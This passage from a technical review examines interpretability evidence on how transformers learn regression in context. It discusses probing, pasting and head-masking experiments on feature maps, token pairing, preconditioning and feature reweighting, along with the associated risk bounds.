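Further experiments in the later version of the study by Guo and colleagues show where the transformers stop matching the construction. When Φ had 8, 12 or 16 layers, the transformers still performed as well as optimal ridge regression, but they seemed to stop computing features at layer 7 and start regressing at layer 8. A 12-layer transformer cannot use a separate layer to compute each of Φ's 16 layers, so it must use a shortcut, which may well exist because the outputs of a random network this deep vary little with the input. When Φ just squared each entry of the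 input, or applied another simple function to it, the features were present within two layers, but the copying still happened in layers 4 to 6. The order of the stages was therefore more consistent than the number of layers each one took.

In a harder version of the task, the labels in each prompt come from one of three possible feature maps. With σ = 0.1, Guo and colleagues could decode all three about equally well in the lower layers, with the lowest errors at layer 3. In the upper layers, the map in use became the easiest to decode, and by the last layer the errors for the other two had returned to the level of the raw input. The model may compute all three maps and then select one, or it may compute general-purpose features that make all three equally decodable. Probing for a fourth, unfamiliar map would help distinguish these explanations. With σ = 0.5, no clear gap appeared between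 the errors for the three maps in the upper layers. Guo and colleagues conjecture that in this case the model finishes all three regressions before choosing one.

### Pasting the upper layers onto a linear problem

If the upper layers implement a general method for linear regression, they should also work on problems with no feature map. Guo and colleagues tested this with a "pasting" experiment. They took a model trained with L = 3, D = 20 and σ = 0.1, and cut it after layer 4, where the error for Φ(x) at the input tokens was lowest. They froze layers 5 to 12 and the final output matrix, and gave these layers new problems with labels yᵢ = ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ plus the same noise. With D = 20, the raw inputs have as many entries as the features they replace.

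Raw inputs don't have the format that layer 5 normally receives, so something has to translate them. Guo and colleagues trained a small embedding for this purpose, in three versions:

| Embedding | What it gives the frozen layers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | A linear map of xᵢ in one token and of yᵢ in the next | Reasonable, not optimal |
| Linear with copying | The same, but with xᵢ also in the label token | Slightly better, not optimal |
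| One transformer layer | The output of a full layer with attention and an MLP | Nearly optimal |

Guo and colleagues also trained a single-layer transformer on the same task, without the frozen layers, to check whether the embedding was solving the problem by itself. Its risk was about 1.01, no better than always predicting zero for a signal of variance 1. This is probably because of the input format. A gradient-descent head needs xⱼ and yⱼ in the same token, and a single-layer model has no earlier layer to bring them together. They offer this as a heuristic argument, not a proof, but the measured risk agrees with it.

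Neither part can do the task alone as given, but together they come close to the optimum. Because the one-layer embedding can barely regress, layers 5 to 12 must do most of the learning from examples. This supports the two-phase interpretation in a way that probes cannot, because it measures what the upper layers do rather than what can be decoded from them. If every layer of the trained model had computed some features and fitted some weights, its upper two thirds would probably have struggled on a problem without Φ. A model trained with σ = 0.5 gave much the same result.

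The first of two doubts about the trained embedding is whether it gives the upper layers input similar to what the lower layers give them. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, studied a similar procedure in image classifiers. They joined the first part of a frozen network to the last part of another, or of the same one, through a linear map with a constant term, and trained only that map. If good performance meant that the two parts used similar representations, every layer should be most compatible with itself. This was true of 64% of layers in convolutional networks and only 24% in small vision transformers. Balogh and Jelasity attribute the failures to training the map only to get the labels right, which can produce hidden states that lead to correct answers but are unlike any the receiving layers normally receive. When they instead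 fitted the map to reproduce the receiving network's own hidden states, every layer was most similar to itself.

Guo and colleagues trained their embedding on the task error alone, and its best version is more powerful than a linear map. The pasting result therefore shows that the upper layers can perform linear regression on suitable input, but it remains open whether the lower layers supply such input. A stricter test would use the original task to fit a linear map from (Φ(xᵢ), yᵢ) to the real hidden states after layer 4, then replace Φ(xᵢ) with a raw input of length 1, with no training on the new problem. Good predictions would link the regression to the format that the lower layers actually produce.

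It is also unclear how much of the success depends on what layers 5 to 12 had learned. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, froze the random initial parameters of two-layer transformers and trained only the vectors that encode the input and output symbols. With hidden states of 1,024 numbers, these models scored 100% on four tasks, including ten-digit addition and finding the value that followed a given marker earlier in the prompt. Guo and colleagues kept the output matrix frozen, so the closest comparison is the variant in which Zhong and Andreas trained only the input side. That variant still scored 100% on three of the tasks, but only 1.2% on unseen pairs in addition modulo 199.

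A natural control for the pasting experiment is therefore to give layers 5 to 12 random parameters and train the same embedding. Guo and colleagues report no such control. Random layers would probably do much worse on their task, because regression needs precise numbers and not just the right symbol. The random transformers of Zhong and Andreas also depended heavily on width, and with hidden states of 16 numbers they found the right value after a marker only 7.5% of the time. But the control is easy to run, and without it we can't tell how much of the near-optimal result comes from training.

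### Sequences without labels

Guo and colleagues repeated the study on sequences in which each vector depends on the k before it:

xᵢ₊₁ = WᵀΦ(xᵢ₋ₖ₊₁, …, xᵢ) + noise,

where the matrix W changes from prompt to prompt and Φ does not. The ideal method must now copy twice. It first brings the previous k − 1 vectors into the current token, because Φ needs all k of them. After computing Φ, it copies the result into the next token, which holds the vector that those features should predict. (A later section covers this kind of pairing in models trained on plain sequences.)

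In a model trained with k = 3 and D = 80, the previous vector was most decodable after layer 3, and the one before it after layer 4. The error for Φ kept falling until layer 6. Features from one step back were decodable at the current token, but those from two or more steps back were not. This supports the account, since there would be no reason for general-purpose mixing of the context to stop at exactly one step. It is less certain that the first copying step comes before the computation of Φ, because with D = 20 the two earlier vectors and the intermediate stages of Φ were all easiest to decode after layer 4.

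### Hidden symbols in a known grammar

The same strategy works wherever a researcher generates the data and knows the ideal intermediate quantities. Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, applied it to an artificial language generated by a context-free grammar, a set of rules that each rewrite one symbol as a short string of others. Repeated rewriting produces a tree whose leaves are the tokens of a sentence. The grammar has three levels of rules and eight symbols at each level. Every symbol has 2 rules that produce a pair and 16 that produce a triple, so a sentence has between 8 and 27 tokens. The transformer receives all tokens but the last, which it has to predict. It never receives the symbols higher up the tree, which replace Φ(x) as the probe targets.

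In the main experiment, pairs and triples are equally likely at every branching, so a few neighbouring tokens can fit several trees, and only the wider context determines which is right. The optimal method for predicting a missing token is the inside-outside algorithm. Its inside pass works upwards from the tokens and computes, for each stretch of the sentence and each symbol, the probability that the symbol generates that stretch. The outside pass then works back down, combining these probabilities with the surrounding context until it reaches the missing token. Parley tested the models on sentences made only of triples, which make up about one in 8,000 training sentences.

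The transformers had 6 or 12 layers and 16 heads per layer, with hidden states of 512 numbers in the smaller model and 256 in the larger. Parley fitted logistic probes on 32,768 sentences for three hidden symbols, which generate tokens 22–24, 19–21 and 1–9. Each probe used the last token of its stretch, since earlier tokens cannot draw on the whole stretch. The prediction error fell in distinct stages during training, so Parley repeated this once for each stage, after 1,024, 16,384, 262,144 and 2,097,152 steps.

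At first the models relied on the two tokens before the missing one, and could not distinguish a real triple from a pair that happened to follow a matching token. Parley's approximate formula gives a loss of 0.52 nats from this confusion, compared with 2.08 for random guessing among eight tokens. Each time the error dropped after that, another symbol became decodable, first the one for tokens 22–24, then 19–21, then 1–9. The symbol for tokens 1–9 became decodable around the middle of the network, at layer 3 of 6 or layer 6 of 12. Probes for the missing token, fitted at the final position, improved gradually through the second half.

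Parley interprets the first half of the network as the inside pass and the second half as the outside pass. A comparison model supports the view that ambiguity requires this arrangement. When every training sentence had the same tree, a three-layer transformer was enough, and each layer added one more level of the grammar to the prediction. On the ambiguous sentences, three-layer transformers did not reach the lowest possible error, even with wider hidden states and after about 10 million steps.

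Unlike the regression study, Parley's links the probes closely to performance, because a symbol becomes decodable at the stage of training when the model starts to benefit from it. The layer where a symbol appears is harder to interpret. The symbol for tokens 1–9 appears twice as deep in the network with twice as many layers, so its layer depends on how the model spreads out the work as well as on how many steps the work requires. Parley also fitted the probes for hidden symbols only on sentences made of triples. These sentences all have the same tree, so the probes' success does not show that the model had identified the tree. The low prediction error is better evidence of that. The gradual improvement in the second half is consistent with an outside pass, but also with many other methods that refine a prediction step by step.

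## Testing whether early layers organise and rescale the prompt's data

A fixed feature map works on one input at a time. Early layers could also prepare the data by combining tokens, either to put each input next to its target or to rescale inputs according to how earlier inputs vary. Von Oswald and colleagues looked for both operations in their 2023 study of sequence prediction, *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*.

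In the basic version of the task, each sequence follows the rule s_{t+1} = W s_t + noise. The state s_t has ten entries, and W is a random orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects the state without changing its length. Every sequence has a new W, so the transformer has to infer it from the states so far. The main models have seven softmax attention layers and train only on predicting the next state, so each state is the target for the one before it.

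### Why an input and its target must share a token

Let Φ be the current estimate of W. One gradient step on the squared error changes the prediction for s_t by

η Σᵢ (s_{i+1} − Φsᵢ) ⟨sᵢ, s_t⟩,

where the sum runs over the earlier states. As in the regression case, a linear attention head can compute this sum if one token holds both sᵢ, for the key, and s_{i+1}, for the value. In the raw sequence each token holds a single state. A linear head can then only multiply each earlier state by itself and by s_t, and never by its successor, which is the product that carries the information about W.

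*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* avoided this problem by pairing inputs and labels in advance. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) lists this pairing as a simplifying assumption of such constructions, along with leaving out softmax and normalisation. It warns that practical transformers violate these assumptions, so the constructions do not explain how those transformers learn in context. The sequence models are a good test of this objection because they start from unpaired tokens and use softmax attention.

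### Finding the copied state

von Oswald and colleagues fitted linear probes to the output of the first attention layer, with a separate probe for each position. At position 50, a probe could recover state 49 almost perfectly, but the error rose quickly for earlier states.

This probe avoids the overlap between target and input that complicates probes for feature maps. W is random and changes with every sequence, so s₄₉ and s₅₀ are uncorrelated across sequences, and no linear function of s₅₀ alone can predict s₄₉ better than always guessing zero. The first layer must therefore have brought in the information about s₄₉ from the previous token.

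Averaged over 2,048 sequences, the first layer's heads put almost all their attention weight on the current or previous token, whatever the states were. Von Oswald and colleagues also measured how strongly the layer's output changes when each earlier state changes. In the trained models, the output was most sensitive to the current and previous states.

None of this shows that later layers learn from the pairs. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which the pairing makes predictions worse. After training, von Oswald and colleagues gave the models ordinary regression prompts, x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …. A model that pairs every token with the one before it will correctly pair x₁ with y₁, but will also pair y₁ with the unrelated x₂. With n examples, this adds n − 1 false pairs to the n real ones. The models did learn from the prompts, but less well than they could have, and their error rose briefly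 before it fell. Least squares fitted to the same mixture of real and false pairs had a similar error curve, including the early rise. Training a separator token to go between the examples improved the predictions considerably. The models therefore made the errors one would expect if they used the copied pairs as training data.

### Longer windows and nonlinear features

In a harder task, the model sees only five numbers at each step, which are random linear combinations of a 15-number hidden state. Without noise, three observations in a row are usually enough to determine the state, since they contain 15 numbers. If zₜ is a vector that stacks enough recent observations, then z_{t+1} is again a linear function of zₜ, and the model can use least squares as before, but it has to copy observations from further back.

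The trained models did copy from further back. At position 50, probes on the first attention layer's output recovered observations 46 to 49 with low error, so each token held about five observations, including the current one. The window may be longer than three because extra observations help average out noise. Transformers with longer hidden states also held the past observations more clearly. The longer window is unlikely to be a side effect of the architecture, because similar seven-layer models copied only one step back when they could see the whole state.

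In a third task, the rule is s_{t+1} = W f(s_t) + noise, where f is a random MLP shared by all sequences. Linear probes could decode f(s_t) and f(s_{t−1}) from the outputs of early MLP layers, much as Guo and colleagues could decode their feature map. The transformers' prediction error also closely followed that of a least-squares method that received the true f(s_t). von Oswald and colleagues describe the pairing as a step that comes after the features are computed. But in these models, too, the output of the first attention layer was already sensitive to previous states, so the two steps probably overlap.

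### The preconditioned input

Once the pairs are in place, later layers can run gradient descent on them. This is slow when past states vary much more in some directions than in others. Let S be the matrix whose columns are the past states. The preconditioned input is

s̃_t = (S Sᵀ + I/λ)⁻¹ s_t,

where 1/λ is the ridge penalty (the earlier formulas used λ itself). It shrinks s_t most in the directions where past states were large. The ridge prediction for the next state is then

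Σᵢ s_{i+1} ⟨sᵢ, s̃_t⟩.

This is the first gradient step from Φ = 0, with s̃_t in place of s_t and η = 1. A single linear attention head can therefore finish the regression once s̃_t is available.

For example, suppose the states have two entries and the target is their sum. The past states are (3, 0) and (0, 1), with targets 3 and 1, so S Sᵀ has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Both weights should be 1. Starting from zero with η = 1/9, one step of gradient descent brings the first weight to 1 and the second to 1/9. The second weight takes 20 steps in total to come within 10% of its correct value, but a step size above 2/9 would make the first weight diverge. For a new state (1, 1), the weights after one step predict 10/9 instead of 2. With no ridge penalty, preconditioning turns (1, 1) into (1/9, 1), and one step with η = 1 then predicts 3 × 1/3 + 1 × 1 = 2.

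Computing the inverse also takes work. A layer can improve an estimate v of s̃_t with the update

v ← v + α(s_t − (S Sᵀ + I/λ)v),

because S Sᵀv = Σᵢ sᵢ⟨sᵢ, v⟩ is another sum that attention can compute. In the example, starting from v = 0, a step with α = 1/9 followed by one with α = 1 gives exactly (1/9, 1). With α = 1/9 at every step, the method would be as slow as gradient descent. The speed comes from varying the steps, and the construction of von Oswald and colleagues gives each layer its own step size and a momentum term.

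The same step sizes would also speed up ordinary gradient descent. But von Oswald and colleagues point out that stacking gradient-descent layers in a GPT-type model gives a biased and probably slower algorithm, because each token can use only earlier ones and so the estimates of W differ between tokens. The updates for s̃_t avoid this because they use only the past states themselves.

"Preconditioning" also has a weaker meaning in this literature. *Context Collapse* presents a result of Ahn and colleagues in which each layer of a linear transformer takes a gradient step multiplied by a matrix. That matrix is a parameter of the layer, so it is the same for every prompt, whereas (S Sᵀ + I/λ)⁻¹ depends on the states in the prompt.

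### Rescaling and prediction improve together

von Oswald and colleagues probed every layer for s̃_t, using a six-step approximation of the inverse as the target, and for the next state s_{t+1}. Both probes improved with depth and with the number of states in the context. This was true of six-layer models with only linear attention, which received paired tokens, and of the seven-layer softmax models, which had to do the pairing themselves. It was also true of the partly observed and nonlinear tasks, with zₜ or f(s_t) in place of s_t.

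The improvement with depth is more informative than the score at any one layer. If past states varied equally in all directions, s̃_t would be a rescaled copy of s_t, and a probe could read it from the raw token. A control experiment supports the idea that the models compute s̃_t to learn from the context. When every training sequence had the same W, six-layer linear models could memorise it and had nothing to learn from the context. Probes for s̃_t in these models did worse overall and barely improved from layer to layer.

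If the models followed the construction exactly, every layer but the last would work on s̃_t, and the last would make the prediction. Probes for the next state would then improve only at the last layer. The probes improved throughout, so von Oswald and colleagues conclude that training produced a hybrid algorithm, which rescales the data and refines the prediction in the same layers. Comparing errors would not have revealed this, because the errors of three-layer and seven-layer transformers fell with context length almost exactly as those of three and seven steps of the pure construction did.

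This complicates the idea of two phases. Guo and colleagues found that features became harder to decode as the prediction improved, which suggests that one part of the network takes over from another. In the sequence models, only the pairing of tokens looks like a separate early phase. Rescaling is a kind of preparation, because it uses the inputs without their targets, but there is no single layer where it ends and learning begins.

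The weights of the linear models did little to settle whether early layers organise and rescale the data. In the single-layer model, they matched one step of gradient descent almost exactly. In the six-layer model, von Oswald and colleagues could reduce each head in each layer from 3,200 parameters to 16 with almost no loss of accuracy, but they found the resulting formula difficult to relate to their construction, so they turned to probes. Some depth seems necessary for noisy systems. *In-Context Learning of Linear Dynamical Systems with Transformers* (2025) proves that a broad class of single-layer linear transformers is fundamentally limited in learning them, and gives an error bound for deep ones.

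### Replacing softmax attention with linear attention

The constructions need linear attention, but the trained models use softmax. To test whether this matters, von Oswald and colleagues recorded the inputs and outputs of one softmax attention layer and trained a linear attention layer to reproduce them. They then replaced the original layer with the linear one, left the rest of the transformer unchanged, and measured the prediction error. They repeated this for each layer and for states with 4 to 60 entries, with contexts four times as long as the state.

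With enough entries in the state, the linear replacements worked very well from the second layer onwards. The first layer's replacement worked less well and did not improve with longer states. This fits the evidence for copying. To copy the previous token, a head needs a weight near one at a single position and near zero everywhere else, which softmax can produce when one score is much larger than the others.

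Unlike a probe, this test changes the model and measures the effect on its output. It gives good evidence that the first attention layer does a different kind of work from the rest. It shows that linear attention is sufficient for whatever the later layers do, but not that they run gradient descent. It also counts against one alternative, in which the second layer looks up the most similar past state and predicts whatever followed it, because such a lookup would need strongly nonlinear attention. The lookup would also become much less accurate as the number of entries grows, whereas least squares is hardly affected.

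### Probes for the moment vector and the weights

In ordinary regression, the moment vector Xᵀy = Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ is a natural quantity to look for. It is proportional to the weights after one gradient step from zero. Akyürek and colleagues probed for Xᵀy and the least-squares weights ŵ in a transformer trained on problems with four features. Their main model has 16 layers and 512-dimensional hidden states, and it receives inputs and labels in separate tokens.

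Both targets describe the whole set of examples, so there was no obvious token to probe. Akyürek and colleagues therefore used a probe that applies a linear map to the hidden states, averages the results using a fixed, learned weight for each position, and feeds the average to a linear model or a two-layer MLP. They trained a separate probe for each layer, target and number of examples.

The probes could not accurately decode either target at the input layer, but they could decode Xᵀy from around layer 7 and ŵ from around layer 12. They drew mainly on the token of the latest label for prompts of up to four examples, and evenly on the label tokens after the fourth for longer prompts. MLP probes were more accurate than linear ones for both targets, so the model probably encodes them nonlinearly, unlike the constructions.

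Because the probe includes an MLP, it may have done some of the computation itself. With one example, Xᵀy is y₁x₁, which an MLP could compute from any hidden state that contains both x₁ and y₁. With more examples, the probe cannot compute Xᵀy from raw tokens, because it averages before applying the MLP, and the averages of the inputs and of the labels do not determine the sum of their products. The results for longer prompts are therefore better evidence that the transformer had computed something close to Xᵀy.

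As a control, Akyürek and colleagues trained a transformer on prompts in which every weight was always 1, so it had nothing to learn from the examples. On prompts with random weights, probes recovered the targets from this model significantly less accurately. Part of the difference may arise because the control model was not trained on such prompts.

The two targets appeared in the order one would expect from the formula ŵ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, but that order is consistent with both gradient descent and ridge regression, so it doesn't identify the algorithm. It also isn't evidence of early preprocessing, because the moment vector already depends on the labels and appeared almost halfway through the network. Earlier layers may have paired inputs with labels, but these probes did not test for that.

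### The same pairing with different later layers

Copying the previous token is useful for more than one method of prediction. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on ten-state Markov chains, in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. Transformers trained on few chains memorised them and used the context to identify which one had generated the sequence. Those trained on more than about 94 chains learned to estimate the transition probabilities from the context, for at least part of training, so they could also predict chains that weren't in the training data.

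At some stages of training, the models used only the frequency of each state, and the first layer spread its attention broadly over the sequence. When they used pairs of neighbouring states, the first layer attended mainly to the previous state. In a simplified attention-only model that learned to generalise, only the first layer did this, and the second layer's preference for particular positions stayed at zero throughout training.

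The second layer used the pairs differently depending on the number of chains. In the models that generalised, it found earlier occurrences of the current state and averaged the states that had followed them. The replacement test gave evidence against this kind of lookup in the continuous systems, but it works well here because the same ten states keep recurring. In the models that memorised, the second layer averaged over all the pairs to form a "task vector", which identified the chain. Copying alone was not enough for this, because an average of plain pairs records how often each state occurs but not which state followed which. The first MLP therefore had to give each pair a nonlinear code before the averaging.

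A probe for the previous state would succeed on the first layer in both cases, so it could not distinguish the two mechanisms. Gibson and colleagues distinguished them by taking the second attention layer's output on a sequence from one memorised chain and inserting it while the model processed a sequence from another. The model then predicted with the first chain's transition probabilities. They also slowed the training of the first layer's attention to the previous state, without changing the architecture. This roughly doubled the number of chains needed for the model to generalise, because memorisation had more time to develop first.

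## The hypothesis that the first layer reweights features by relevance

Chen and colleagues propose that a transformer's first layer uses the prompt's labels to reweight features by their relevance to the task, before the later layers run gradient descent. The hypothesis came from experiments on how trained models use their attention heads. Feature maps, pairing and rescaling can all prepare a prompt's data without determining which features are relevant.

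### Extra heads help when few features matter

Each input in these experiments has d = 16 independent standard Gaussian features. Chen and colleagues create w by drawing 16 standard Gaussian numbers, keeping s = 4 of them at random positions and setting the others to zero. Always predicting zero has an average excess risk of 4. With 12 noiseless examples, least squares has an excess risk of 4 × (1 − 12/16) = 1, because the examples carry no information about four of the 16 directions in which w could point. No method that treats all directions alike can do better, so a model with a lower risk must be using the sparsity.

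The transformers have three to six layers, with one, two, four or eight heads per layer, and no position encodings. A layer's 256 numbers are divided among its heads, so models with more heads have narrower heads but the same number of parameters. Training prompts contain 12 examples and four queries, and the noise level σ ranges from 0 to 0.8.

Given only a few examples, the trained models had lower risk than least squares or ridge regression. Models with four or eight heads usually did better than models with one. When Chen and colleagues made all 16 features relevant, they saw no clear difference between head counts.

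This control matters because extra heads can also help for reasons unrelated to sparsity. In *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, He, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained one-layer softmax models on ordinary regression, where every feature affects the label. Let aᵢ = ⟨xᵢ, x⟩ be the similarity between example i and the query, and ā the average similarity. If a head multiplies these similarities by a small number c, its softmax weights over the n examples are roughly (1/n)(1 + c(aᵢ − ā)). Its output is the average label plus a multiple of Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)yᵢ, and only the second part resembles a gradient step. The trained models learned some heads with positive c and others with negative c, and subtracted one group's output from the other's. This cancels the average label, and the result closely approximates one step of gradient descent, which a single head did not achieve. *Superiority of Multi-Head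 Attention* also proves an advantage for several heads in linear regression, provided the hidden states are large enough.

This effect probably doesn't explain the sparse results. He and colleagues cite earlier work in which using more than two heads brought no further gain, but on the sparse task, models with four or eight heads beat those with two. The effect should also help on dense problems, but there the deeper models of Chen and colleagues showed no clear gain from extra heads.

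### What happens when heads are missing

To measure how important a head is, Chen and colleagues set its output to zero, leave the rest of the model unchanged and record the rise in excess risk. They then divide this rise by the total for all heads in the same layer, each masked separately:

share of head j = Δℰⱼ / Σₖ Δℰₖ.

In the first layer the heads had similar shares of importance, while in each later layer one head stood out. For a model with four layers of four heads, Chen and colleagues plot shares from about 0.1 to 0.6, where equal importance would give 0.25. Even where one head has a share of 0.6, the other three together account for 0.4, so one head dominates but the others also matter.

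The shares are averages over models trained at five noise levels, and Chen and colleagues rank the heads within each layer before averaging. Some head always ranks first, so ranking exaggerates the inequality between heads, but it does so in every layer and can't explain the contrast between the first layer and the rest. Masking heads one at a time can also hide the importance of two heads that do the same work, because removing either one has little effect.

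Removing several heads at once avoids this problem. Chen and colleagues kept every head in the first layer but only the most important one in each later layer, and trained the pruned model for another 60,000 steps. They then fitted linear probes for the query's label at every layer. In almost all settings, the probes at each layer did about as well on the pruned model as on the original, and better than on a model trained with only one head in every layer.

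The pruned model's remaining later heads are only 64 or 32 numbers wide, compared with 256 in the single-head model, so the pruned model's advantage most likely comes from the first layer. But it also started from the parameters of a successful multi-head model and had more training in total. Training the pruned architecture from scratch would separate these explanations. After retraining, one head per later layer is enough, but the original model may still have used more.

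### The algorithm

In this task the expected product of feature j and the label, E[xⱼy], equals wⱼ, because the features are independent and have variance 1. It is zero for every irrelevant feature. The correlation from the first section, r̂ⱼ = (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢⱼyᵢ, estimates this expectation from the prompt. The algorithm multiplies each feature by its r̂ⱼ, which turns the examples and the query into x̃ᵢ and x̃. It then runs gradient descent on the examples (x̃ᵢ, yᵢ), starting from v = 0, and predicts ⟨v, x̃⟩.

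The prediction equals ⟨w, x⟩, with weights wⱼ = r̂ⱼvⱼ on the original features. The gradient for vⱼ contains one factor of r̂ⱼ, and converting vⱼ back to wⱼ adds another. Reweighting is therefore equivalent to ordinary gradient descent on w with a separate step size, ηr̂ⱼ², for each feature. Negative correlations cause no problems because squaring r̂ⱼ removes the sign.

For example, suppose that w = (2, 0), the inputs are (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and the labels are 2, 2 and −2. Then

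r̂₁ = (2 + 2 + 2)/3 = 2 and r̂₂ = (2 − 2 − 2)/3 = −2/3.

The second feature has no effect on the labels but correlates with them. Its step size is 4η/9, compared with 4η for the first feature. If we ignore the correlation between the two features, gradient descent learns the irrelevant one nine times more slowly.

After one step on the raw data with η = 1, the weights go from (0, 0) to (2, −2/3), and the prediction for the query (1, 1) is 1.33 instead of 2. After one step on the reweighted data with η = 1/4, the weights go from (0, 0) to (2, −2/27), and the prediction is 1.93.

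With more steps, both versions reach (2, 0), because three noiseless examples are enough to determine two weights. Whenever the examples determine all the weights, gradient descent converges to least squares with or without reweighting, so reweighting affects the result only if descent stops early. When there are fewer examples than features, as in the 12-example prompts used in training, the reweighted version converges to the perfect fit with the smallest Σⱼ wⱼ²/r̂ⱼ², so it tends to put more weight on features with strong correlations.

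At that size the reweighting is rough. With 12 noiseless examples, the root-mean-square value of r̂ⱼ is 1.19 for relevant features and 0.58 for irrelevant ones, so the average step sizes differ only by a factor of about four. A relevant feature can also have an r̂ⱼ close to zero, in which case the algorithm hardly learns it.

Chen and colleagues also ran the algorithm directly on data, without a transformer, at five noise levels. With the step size tuned for each dataset, gradient descent converged better and reached a lower risk on the reweighted data than on the raw data. This supports the algorithm as a method for sparse regression. It is less clear how much the algorithm could achieve inside the trained models, because the plotted runs take about 9,000 gradient steps, while a six-layer transformer has only five layers left after the first.

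### One head per feature

Chen and colleagues prove that a single layer of linear attention can carry out the reweighting if it has one head for each feature. The input matrix first arranges each token's hidden state in d blocks of three numbers, with (xⱼ, y, 0) in block j. Head j uses only this block. Its key at example i is yᵢ/n, its value there is xᵢⱼ, and its query at the receiving token is that token's own xⱼ. Linear attention multiplies the three and sums over the examples:

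Σᵢ xᵢⱼ · (yᵢ/n) · xⱼ = r̂ⱼxⱼ.

The head writes the result into the empty third place in the block, and the layer's output matrix gathers the d results next to the label. The hidden state needs 3d numbers, or 48 for 16 features. The gradient-descent head from the first section can then use x̃ᵢ instead of xᵢ, so each further one-head layer adds one gradient step.

The first layer uses so many heads because each head computes only one score for each pair of tokens and multiplies the whole value vector by it. Reweighting feature 1 requires the score yᵢx₁/n and reweighting feature 2 requires yᵢx₂/n, so one linear head can't produce both reweighted features. This matches the observed pattern of many heads in the first layer and one afterwards.

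The trained models do not match the construction exactly, however. The construction needs 16 heads for 16 features, and the models had at most eight. They also had softmax attention and MLPs, which the construction leaves out. These parts might let eight heads approximate the reweighting, but Chen and colleagues do not show how, and they list the role of MLPs as an open question. If the hypothesis is right, going from eight heads to 16 might improve the models further, which would be easy to test.

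### The risk bounds

The next question is whether reweighting should help in theory. Chen and colleagues analyse a slightly different version of the task, in which each relevant weight is +1/√s or −1/√s, so w has length 1. They assume that n is at least of the order of t²s³d^(2/3), where t is the number of gradient steps. For suitable choices of η and t, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the excess risk after reweighting is then at most a constant times

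σ² · log²(ns/σ²) · log²(d/δ) · (s/n + ds²/n²).

They compare this with lower bounds for the standard methods. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds are:

| Method | More examples than features | Fewer examples than features |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting, then gradient descent (at most) | σ²(s/n + ds²/n²) | σ²(s/n + ds²/n²) |
| Least squares, ridge regression or plain gradient descent (at least) | σ²d/n | 1 − n/d + σ²n/d |

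The term s/n is the error from estimating s weights from noisy labels, about σ²/n per weight. A learner that knew the relevant features in advance would also have this error.

The term ds²/n² comes from having to find the relevant features. Because r̂ⱼ is not exactly zero for irrelevant features, noise enters through all d features. The proof bounds the squared error in each r̂ⱼ by about s/n, and the total noise from d features by about σ²d/n. A second factor of s arises because the relevant features have a variance of only 1/s after reweighting. Gradient descent therefore needs about s times as much total step size to learn them, and it accumulates more noise as it does so.

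Least squares has to estimate all d weights, which adds σ²d/n to the error. With fewer examples than features, it also misses the part of w outside the span of the examples, which makes up 1 − n/d of w's squared length. For ridge regression, the proof has an extra factor of 1/(1 + λ)² on the noise terms, so the bound is weak when the penalty is large.

When n is large, the first term dominates and reweighting reduces the risk by a factor of about d/s. Chen and colleagues point out that this matches the lasso, a standard method for sparse problems that sets many weights to exactly zero by penalising the sum of the absolute values of the weights. When there are fewer examples than features, their bound is worse than the lasso's.

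The theorem doesn't account for the results with 12 examples. With d = 16, s = 4 and n = 12,

s/n + ds²/n² = 0.33 + 1.78 ≈ 2.1,

while d/n is about 1.3. For these values of d and s, the first expression falls below the second only from 22 examples onwards. Strictly, the case with fewer examples than features applies here, so the right comparison is between 2.1σ² and 0.25 + 0.75σ². At σ = 0.8 this comes to 1.35 against 0.73, again in favour of the standard methods. At σ = 0.1 it comes to 0.02 against 0.26, which seems to favour reweighting, but for δ = 0.1 the omitted logarithms multiply the first number by about 1,850. The bound is then far above 1, the risk of always predicting zero.

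The condition on the number of examples is a bigger obstacle. Up to a constant, it requires about 400 examples for one gradient step and 3,700 for the three steps available to a four-layer model. Under this condition, the theorem covers prompts with fewer examples than features only if d exceeds about s⁹t⁶, which is 262,144 for s = 4 and a single step.

This pessimism comes partly from the proof rather than the algorithm. For these inputs the average squared error in r̂ⱼ is (1 + wⱼ² + σ²)/n, without the factor of s. A sharper argument should therefore reduce the second term to ds/n², the form that Chen and colleagues use for prompts with few examples. The total would then be 0.78 instead of 2.1. But the condition on n would still fail, so the evidence for an advantage at 12 examples is empirical.

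### Whether trained models use the algorithm

The proofs show that a transformer with enough heads can reweight features and that doing so helps in some sparse problems. It is a conjecture that trained transformers do this, and Chen and colleagues do not analyse how training could lead to it. The best support for the conjecture is the control with 16 relevant features, where extra heads did not help. If extra heads served some general purpose, such as rescaling the inputs without using the labels, they should have helped there too.

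The masking results are harder to interpret. One would expect the heads in the first layer to be equally important if each reweighted its own features, but also if they shared almost any other work. Chen and colleagues compare the performance of the models trained on dense problems but do not report masking results for them. If those models have the same pattern of heads, finding relevant features does not explain the pattern.

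Their experiment with GPT-type models raises a similar doubt. These models had eight heads per layer and received inputs and labels as separate tokens. Masking gave a similar pattern, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that the algorithm may extend to such models. But with separate tokens, an early layer must first combine each input with its label, as in the models of Guo and colleagues. In a construction with linear attention, the reweighting could then begin only in the second layer, so an even pattern in the first layer would more likely reflect the pairing of inputs with labels.

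Another experiment used correlated features, with covariance I + ζS, where S is a matrix of ones and ζ goes up to 0.4. The results were similar to those for independent features, even though correlation makes E[xⱼy] nonzero for irrelevant features. At ζ = 0.4, its typical size is 0.8 for irrelevant features and 1.6 for relevant ones, so even perfect estimates would separate the two groups poorly. Either a rough separation is good enough, or the extra heads help in some other way.

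The linear probes in the pruning experiment do not show whether the first layer reweights features, because their target was the label rather than the reweighted features. The sum of the query's reweighted features, Σⱼ r̂ⱼxⱼ, is exactly the prediction of ordinary gradient descent after one step with η = 1. Across prompts no feature is more important than another, so the best linear probe for the label on these features would only scale this sum. With ten noiseless examples, as in the pruning experiment, that probe's excess risk would be about 2.5.

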